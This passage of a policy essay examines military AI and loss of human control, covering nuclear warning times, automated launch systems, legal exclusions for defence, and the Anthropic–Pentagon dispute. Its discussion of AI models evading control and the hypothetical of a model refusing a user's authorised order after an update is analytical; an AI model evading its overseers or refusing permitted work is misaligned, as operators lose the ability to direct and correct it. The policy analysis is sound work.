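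Dangerous incidents are fairly common, and most do not lead to war. Lin-Greenberg recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy did not order a strike in response, but said that the United States should bomb the missile sites if they fired on more planes. The two governments reached a settlement the next day. If Kennedy had programmed a machine in advance to bomb any site that fired on an American plane, it might have killed Soviet soldiers within the hour.

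Machine speed weakens the historical argument, because Trachtenberg and Reiter studied leaders who had hours or days between an incident and a decision. Their work suggests that leaders usually use that time to avoid wars they don't want, but it can't show what happens when they don't have it.

But even if automated forces start a war, leaders can still decide whether to continue it. Suppose two fleets exchange fire for four minutes before anyone can intervene, and 600 sailors die. Leaders would still have to decide whether to send more ships, and either side could stop, although restraint would be much harder than it was for Kennedy, who had lost one pilot. The main exception is nuclear war, in which the first few minutes could do irreparable damage.

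### Minutes of nuclear warning

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Both countries have built forces that should survive a first strike, but Scharre notes that one could still put the victim at a severe disadvantage. Leaders therefore have an incentive to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, and may have only minutes to decide.

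AI could give leaders more or less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Suppose a rival's weapons take 30 minutes to arrive, and staff need 12 minutes to detect and confirm the attack and 10 to carry out an order. The leader then has eight minutes to decide. If AI halves the time needed for detection and confirmation, the leader has 14 minutes. But if the rival adopts weapons that arrive in 20 minutes, the leader has only four, even with AI.

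Experts disagree about military AI partly because they have different uses of it in mind. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an optimistic school that expects AI to make early warning more accurate and give leaders longer to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may instead leave less time to respond. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure lists of options that neglect more creative solutions. The optimists are mostly thinking of AI in the defender's sensors, and the pessimists of AI throughout both sides' forces.

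In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression, and the resulting bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, even though the program only gave advice. That year, which was also the year of Petrov's false alarm, the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

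Modern systems would face a similar problem, because there is hardly any real data on nuclear war to train them on. Enemies could also tamper with the systems. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some players could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, came much closer to an automatic launch. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

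Perimeter may have reduced the danger from false alarms, since a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow an attack can wait to see whether missiles land. But it also moved the decision to retaliate to an officer who was cut off from the leadership and knew little about what had happened.

People might be unable to intervene even when they have time. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear war describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to reach the American coast after an American first strike. At about 100 km/h, it would take almost three days to travel 7,000 km. Leaders could change their minds in that time, but they might have no way to recall the drone because radio signals travel poorly through water.

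### Why a government might give up control on purpose

In most of these cases, losing control is a side effect of seeking speed or reliability, but it can also be the aim. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

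A nuclear threat, like a driver's promise not to swerve in a game of chicken, is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. Suppose Russia threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defends Estonia. If NATO does so anyway, Russia loses 10 by backing down, or 100 by carrying out the threat and suffering retaliation. It would rather back down, NATO knows this, and the threat fails. Now suppose Russia gives the decision to a machine that will launch automatically and can't be overridden. NATO then has to choose between abandoning Estonia and suffering a nuclear attack. It may well abandon Estonia, in which case Russia has gained by giving up its own option to back down.

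The machine might also launch by mistake. If a mistake would do Russia 100 units of harm and winning would spare it 10, this crude calculation favours using the machine as long as the chance of a mistake is below 10%. Russia's calculation leaves out deaths in other countries. If both sides hand control to machines with incompatible red lines, neither side can back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such threats work in three experiments with British participants. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Participants read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Putin would decide whether to launch or an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version of the explicit threat, while Members of Parliament read both in random order.

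The first experiment included a sentence saying outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The other two left that sentence out, so the threats differed less starkly. The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary explicit one.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% and 38.5%) |
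| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the oddest. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not think it was more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Because the result comes from only 117 MPs and is one of several comparisons, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

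The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting rivals to believe it, by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Outside the scenario, a government could announce an automatic launcher and secretly keep an override, and its rivals would have trouble finding out. The verification problem that makes AI arms control so difficult therefore also makes this kind of threat harder to believe. Perimeter, by contrast, could do little to frighten anyone because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

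If a government built such a launcher and it fired as instructed, this would not count as loss of control over AI as defined here, because the machine would have done what its operators authorised. It would not be a gradual erosion of human agency either, because the government would have deliberately given up the chance to refuse.

Deliberately making automated forces impossible to switch off is a better candidate for a danger specific to military AI than automation bias is. A state might gain territory this way, whereas a hospital gains nothing by making its software impossible to switch off. The idea is not entirely new. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave officers authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, and Schwartz and Horowitz treat giving that authority to a machine as a closely related policy. Because an officer can still refuse at the last moment, delegating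 to a person is safer but makes a less convincing threat.

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss building automated "firebreaks" into their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would help prevent accidental escalation, but a government that wants its rival to believe it can no longer stop escalation would have a reason to refuse them, or to remove them in a crisis.

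The experiments did find drawbacks that might discourage it. Explicit nuclear threats of either kind increased the British public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that rearmament takes years, while a concession can come within days, so a leader who expects to lose a crisis might still take the risk.

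## Do the rules on AI risk reach the military?

Kimball's firebreaks would need a rule requiring governments to build them, and no existing rules clearly cover that. Some recent AI laws list loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, but most of these laws exclude the armed forces. Military rules mostly deal with weapons and with whether an attack is lawful. If neither set of rules covers the danger of a war that nobody chose, that may be the most practical argument for a separate category of harm.

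### Civilian laws that name loss of control

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how to comply. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

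This definition covers a runaway system but not an officer who has stopped reading the evidence. The code's list of possible sources of risk comes closer to the military worries. It includes the level of human oversight, unreliable performance, use of a model for tasks it isn't suited to, and conflict with other AI systems. Much of the list would apply to a targeting cell.

The EU AI Act's *Article 2*, as amended in 2026, excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. It also deals with products that have both civilian and military uses.

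| Case | Who has duties under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Targeting software that a company sells only to an army | Nobody |
| A chatbot that a company sells to businesses and to an army | The company, but not the army |
| An army's image-recognition software, which the police later borrow | The police, unless the software already complies |

The chatbot case matters most now, because armed forces increasingly use commercial models. The company has to assess whether people could lose control of its model in general. It can probably finish that assessment without considering what would happen if an intelligence analyst relied on the model during a crisis with China, because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market.

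A court might narrow part of the exclusion. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal blog post, argues that the national security exception conflicts with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A narrower exception would probably affect police and intelligence agencies more than armies, since the recital gives separate reasons for excluding defence.

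California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

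Suppose investigators found that a chatbot had put the school in Minab on a target list. The strike killed about 170 people, far more than the threshold, but the model would not have evaded anyone's control. If an officer's approval counted as meaningful oversight, the case would fall outside the definition even without the exclusion for the federal government.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and the definition does not contain the exclusion for federal activity. Read literally, the law might require a company to tell California that its model had gone out of control in an American military drone. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept this, and the company might never learn what happened on a classified network. A developer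 would not have to report the near miss over the Chinese ship, because nobody was hurt.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature a treaty on AI and human rights that has a simpler exclusion. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. The treaty contains general duties on oversight and accountability but doesn't treat loss of control as a separate risk.

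The UN General Assembly also excluded the military domain when it created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts are to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their mandate covers risks in general, so they can study loss of control over civilian AI but not over military AI.

These exclusions are understandable, because governments guard their powers over defence and many would have refused to sign a treaty that let outsiders inspect their military software. But as a result, the people who know most about loss of control have no mandate to examine some of the places where it could do the most harm.

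### What the laws of war cover

The exclusions would matter much less if international law dealt with the same dangers. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful to use. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

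These reviews are not designed to detect escalation. For example, naval drones that hunt a rival's missile submarines should pass easily because submarines are lawful targets with no civilians on board, but the drones could make the rival more likely to fire first.

The same protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. People who use decision-support software still have this duty. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it may be breaking the law, whether software or a colleague compiled the list.

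The laws of war address the erosion of human agency when civilians might die, but they give much less guidance when the harm is a wider war. The UN Charter restricts when governments may use force and allows self-defence against an armed attack. Lawyers still argue about how far an honest mistake excuses a government that responds to an attack that never happened, and no rule sets a standard for software that leads to such a mistake.

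### What the Pentagon requires of its own systems

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is probably the closest that military rules come to a standard for loss of control. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers must test the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. A drone swarm that ignored its recall for twenty minutes would clearly fail to meet the directive's requirements.

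The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as the supervised guns that defend ships against missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Maven falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon strikes something its operators did not mean to hit. This helps prevent accidental escalation but not inadvertent escalation, in which the weapon hits what the commander chose.

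In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in general. One of them is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. This principle is sensible, but it would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because the analyst had no reason to switch off a chatbot that seemed to be working.

### Summits, resolutions and one sentence from Lima

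Governments have dealt with decision support mainly in non-binding texts. A political declaration launched by the United States in 2023 and endorsed by more than 50 countries calls for training the people who use or approve military AI so that they resist automation bias. Few official documents mention automation bias by name.

The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, cover uses from weapons to planning software. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a call to action that mentioned unintended escalation. The next year in Seoul, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a longer document, but China did not. Although the summits' documents have become more detailed, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed in Spain in February 2026. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries whose rivalry worries people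 most, was among them.

The UN General Assembly addresses autonomous weapons separately from other military AI. Human Rights Watch's *UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) describes Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons, which passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The resolution concerns only weapons, but it lists miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers. In another resolution the same month, the Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, which includes decision support. A third resolution, in late 2025, called for human control over nuclear command systems that contain AI. Well over 100 countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

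The shortest and most important agreement between rivals came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side promised inspections or gave up any system it was known to have. Still, two nuclear powers made the commitment publicly, and it directly addressed the most dangerous form of military AI.

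However, the statement covers only the last step. A president who personally orders a launch because an AI system has reported incoming missiles would fully comply with it. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Under that wording, someone like Petrov would have to review the sensors' warnings before they reached the president. The Seoul document used almost the same words.

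### Two more years in Geneva

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have come closest to producing new law. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text that almost everyone else supports. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate a treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

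Before the conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules that could stop or limit killing by machines without human control (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines (KPBS, *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules*, 2026). The delegates settled on two more years of work at 4:30 a.m. on the last day.

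A group of government experts will now draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions seem fair, because the countries have agreed to draft an instrument after more than ten years of discussion, but any of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

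Even a strong treaty would leave much of the danger in place, because the mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. The treaty would not affect warning systems, chatbots that draft intelligence reports, or targeting systems whose recommendations a person approves.

| Rule or text | Binding? | Does it cover decision support? | Does it cover escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of new weapons under the 1977 protocol | Yes, for its members | Disputed | No |
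| Duty to verify targets | Yes, for its members | Yes, through the person who decides | No, it protects civilians |
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | Not as a separate system | Only by reducing mistaken attacks |
| REAIM documents | No | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Resolution 79/62 | No | No | It lists escalation as a danger |
| 2025 resolution on nuclear command | No | Yes, in nuclear command | Yes, for nuclear weapons |
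| Biden and Xi's statement | No | No | Only at the final decision |
| Geneva mandate of November 2026 | Not yet decided | No | Only through limits on weapons |

The rules that bind governments mostly concern weapons and civilians, while the texts that mention both decision support and escalation are voluntary. This gap is smaller than it first appears, because a government that wanted to act on the voluntary texts would already have much of the wording it needs.

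### Whose control?

"Human control" can mean control by different people. An operator wants to be able to stop a machine, and a commander wants the unit to carry out the plan. A government wants its armed forces to follow its decisions, and the company that supplies a model may want a say in what the military uses it for. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was between a supplier and a government.

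According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to deploy models on classified government networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of its dispute with the Pentagon. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

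The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* begins by setting out Anthropic's position that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic trained Claude, so it presumably knows more about the model's weaknesses than most officers do. If Anthropic is right, removing the restriction on this use would make operators and commanders more likely to lose control of a weapon.

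The best argument for the government is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or change an important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Suppose the military has approved a weapon that relies on an AI model to defend a port against drones, and an update makes the model refuse to help run it. People in the port could die because of a choice no elected official made.

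The two sides were closer on the use of AI weapons than this suggests, and disagreed mainly about who would decide on it later. In February a Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's restriction would have barely limited the department at the time. But Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after a review. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own, while it would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract.

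Courts have ruled both ways, under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently blocked one of the two designations. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that Lin found unlawful retaliation and due process violations, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

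On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" one. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. In its view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic for its views.

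Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now give the same label to any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. National Law Review notes that the reasoning could apply to a company that merely sends out software updates or cuts off customers who don't pay. This is a serious problem for safety as well as for business, because a supplier that fears the label may be slower to tell the military that its model is unsuitable for a task.

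*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed this on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

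Both sides have cited the fact that AI is unpredictable and opaque. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". They saw this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the supplier, but it is also a good reason not to put the model in charge of a weapon, whoever supplies it.

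The dispute does not affect most decision support. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would stop an officer from using Claude to suggest targets, as long as a person makes the final decision. The outcome in court will not give more time to an operator who has a minute to check each target.

It does show why a definition of lost control needs to specify whose control is lost. SB 53 refers to a model that evades the control of its developer "or user". If Claude refused a Pentagon order because of its training, it would be outside its user's control but within its developer's. If it obeyed despite that training, the reverse would be true. For unintended escalation, the government's control probably matters most, because governments decide whether to go to war. But even a government with perfect control over its own AI can frighten a rival into firing first.

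### What a separate category would add

The most obvious benefit of a distinct category is that someone would be responsible for the problem. Directive 3000.09 requires named senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon. It requires nothing similar when a command starts using a chatbot to write intelligence reports. An official responsible for unintended escalation could require the same kind of approval for software that feeds into warnings or decisions about force.

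That official could also collect reports of near misses. Suppose one in 10,000 AI-assisted intelligence reports contains a dangerous error, and each of ten commands writes 5,000 such reports a year. Each command would see an error about once every two years and might well dismiss it as bad luck. An official who received reports from all ten would see about five a year and could look for a common cause.

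The EU's code has a usable definition of a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. But suppliers see only part of what happens, so users would have to report too, and an analyst who expects to be punished for trusting a chatbot has reason to keep quiet. There is a precedent in military aviation, where American investigators keep safety inquiries separate from disciplinary ones so that pilots will speak openly.

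Tests could also cover how tired staff and a model behave together hours into a crisis, with a deadline approaching and false reports coming in. A weapons review can establish that a system identifies tanks correctly, and a developer's tests can establish that a model does not resist being switched off, but neither would show this. Armed forces already run war games with human players, so they could add the models they plan to use and record who notices the errors.

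Talks between rivals may be the hardest benefit for civilian bodies to provide. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, and their navies met regularly to discuss incidents. The agreement did not require either side to reveal how its ships worked. Similar rules for uncrewed boats could specify how close they may come to a foreign warship and how to report a malfunction. The other side can watch where a boat goes, so these rules would avoid part of the verification problem that makes software so hard to limit.

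None of this strictly requires a new category. Congress could pass a law on near misses without anyone revising a list of AI risks, and if a category were added, someone would still have to appoint an official or fund a war game. But a category can matter when rules depend on it. Every developer who signs the EU code has to assess loss of control because it is on the code's list of specified risks, but they can leave out unintended military escalation because it is not listed.

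### What it might cost

A separate category could divide people who need to work together. The same companies train the models that armies and hospitals use, and few people are good at testing the most advanced models. If some of these testers move to classified military work, civilian testers may not hear about faults the military finds. It is easier for the armed forces to learn about faults that civilians find, because civilian results are often public, but someone in the armed forces still has to read them.

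Civilian regulators already largely ignore military use of AI. The EU, the Council of Europe and the UN all excluded defence from their rules although no separate category of harm existed for military AI. Keeping the danger under a general heading has therefore not brought it within those rules, which weakens another worry about creating a separate category, that civilian regulators would then feel free to ignore military use.

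A new category could still widen the exclusions. At present, a company that sells the same chatbot to businesses and to an army keeps its duties under the EU's AI Act. If the army had its own safety regime, the company might argue that only that regime applied to the military version. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the company's duty to assess the model and adding a duty for armed forces to assess how they use it. The company and the armed forces would then have to report serious faults to each other, with secret details removed.

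A broad category may also be harder to negotiate. The countries in Geneva took more than a decade to agree to draft rules on autonomous weapons alone. Adding planning software, intelligence analysis and early warning would give reluctant governments more to object to. Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow sentence, while the broader REAIM documents lost China's support and then America's. A government could use the broad category to organise its own work and still bring narrow proposals to its rivals, starting with nuclear warning and uncrewed vessels.

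Finally, the owner might not be independent. A defence ministry that investigates its own near misses has reasons to find few, and one that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of replacing demanding safety standards with vaguer ones, and a military office could do the same in secret. Inspectors with security clearances who report to a parliament or a court would reduce this risk, but only in countries where those bodies can overrule the armed forces.
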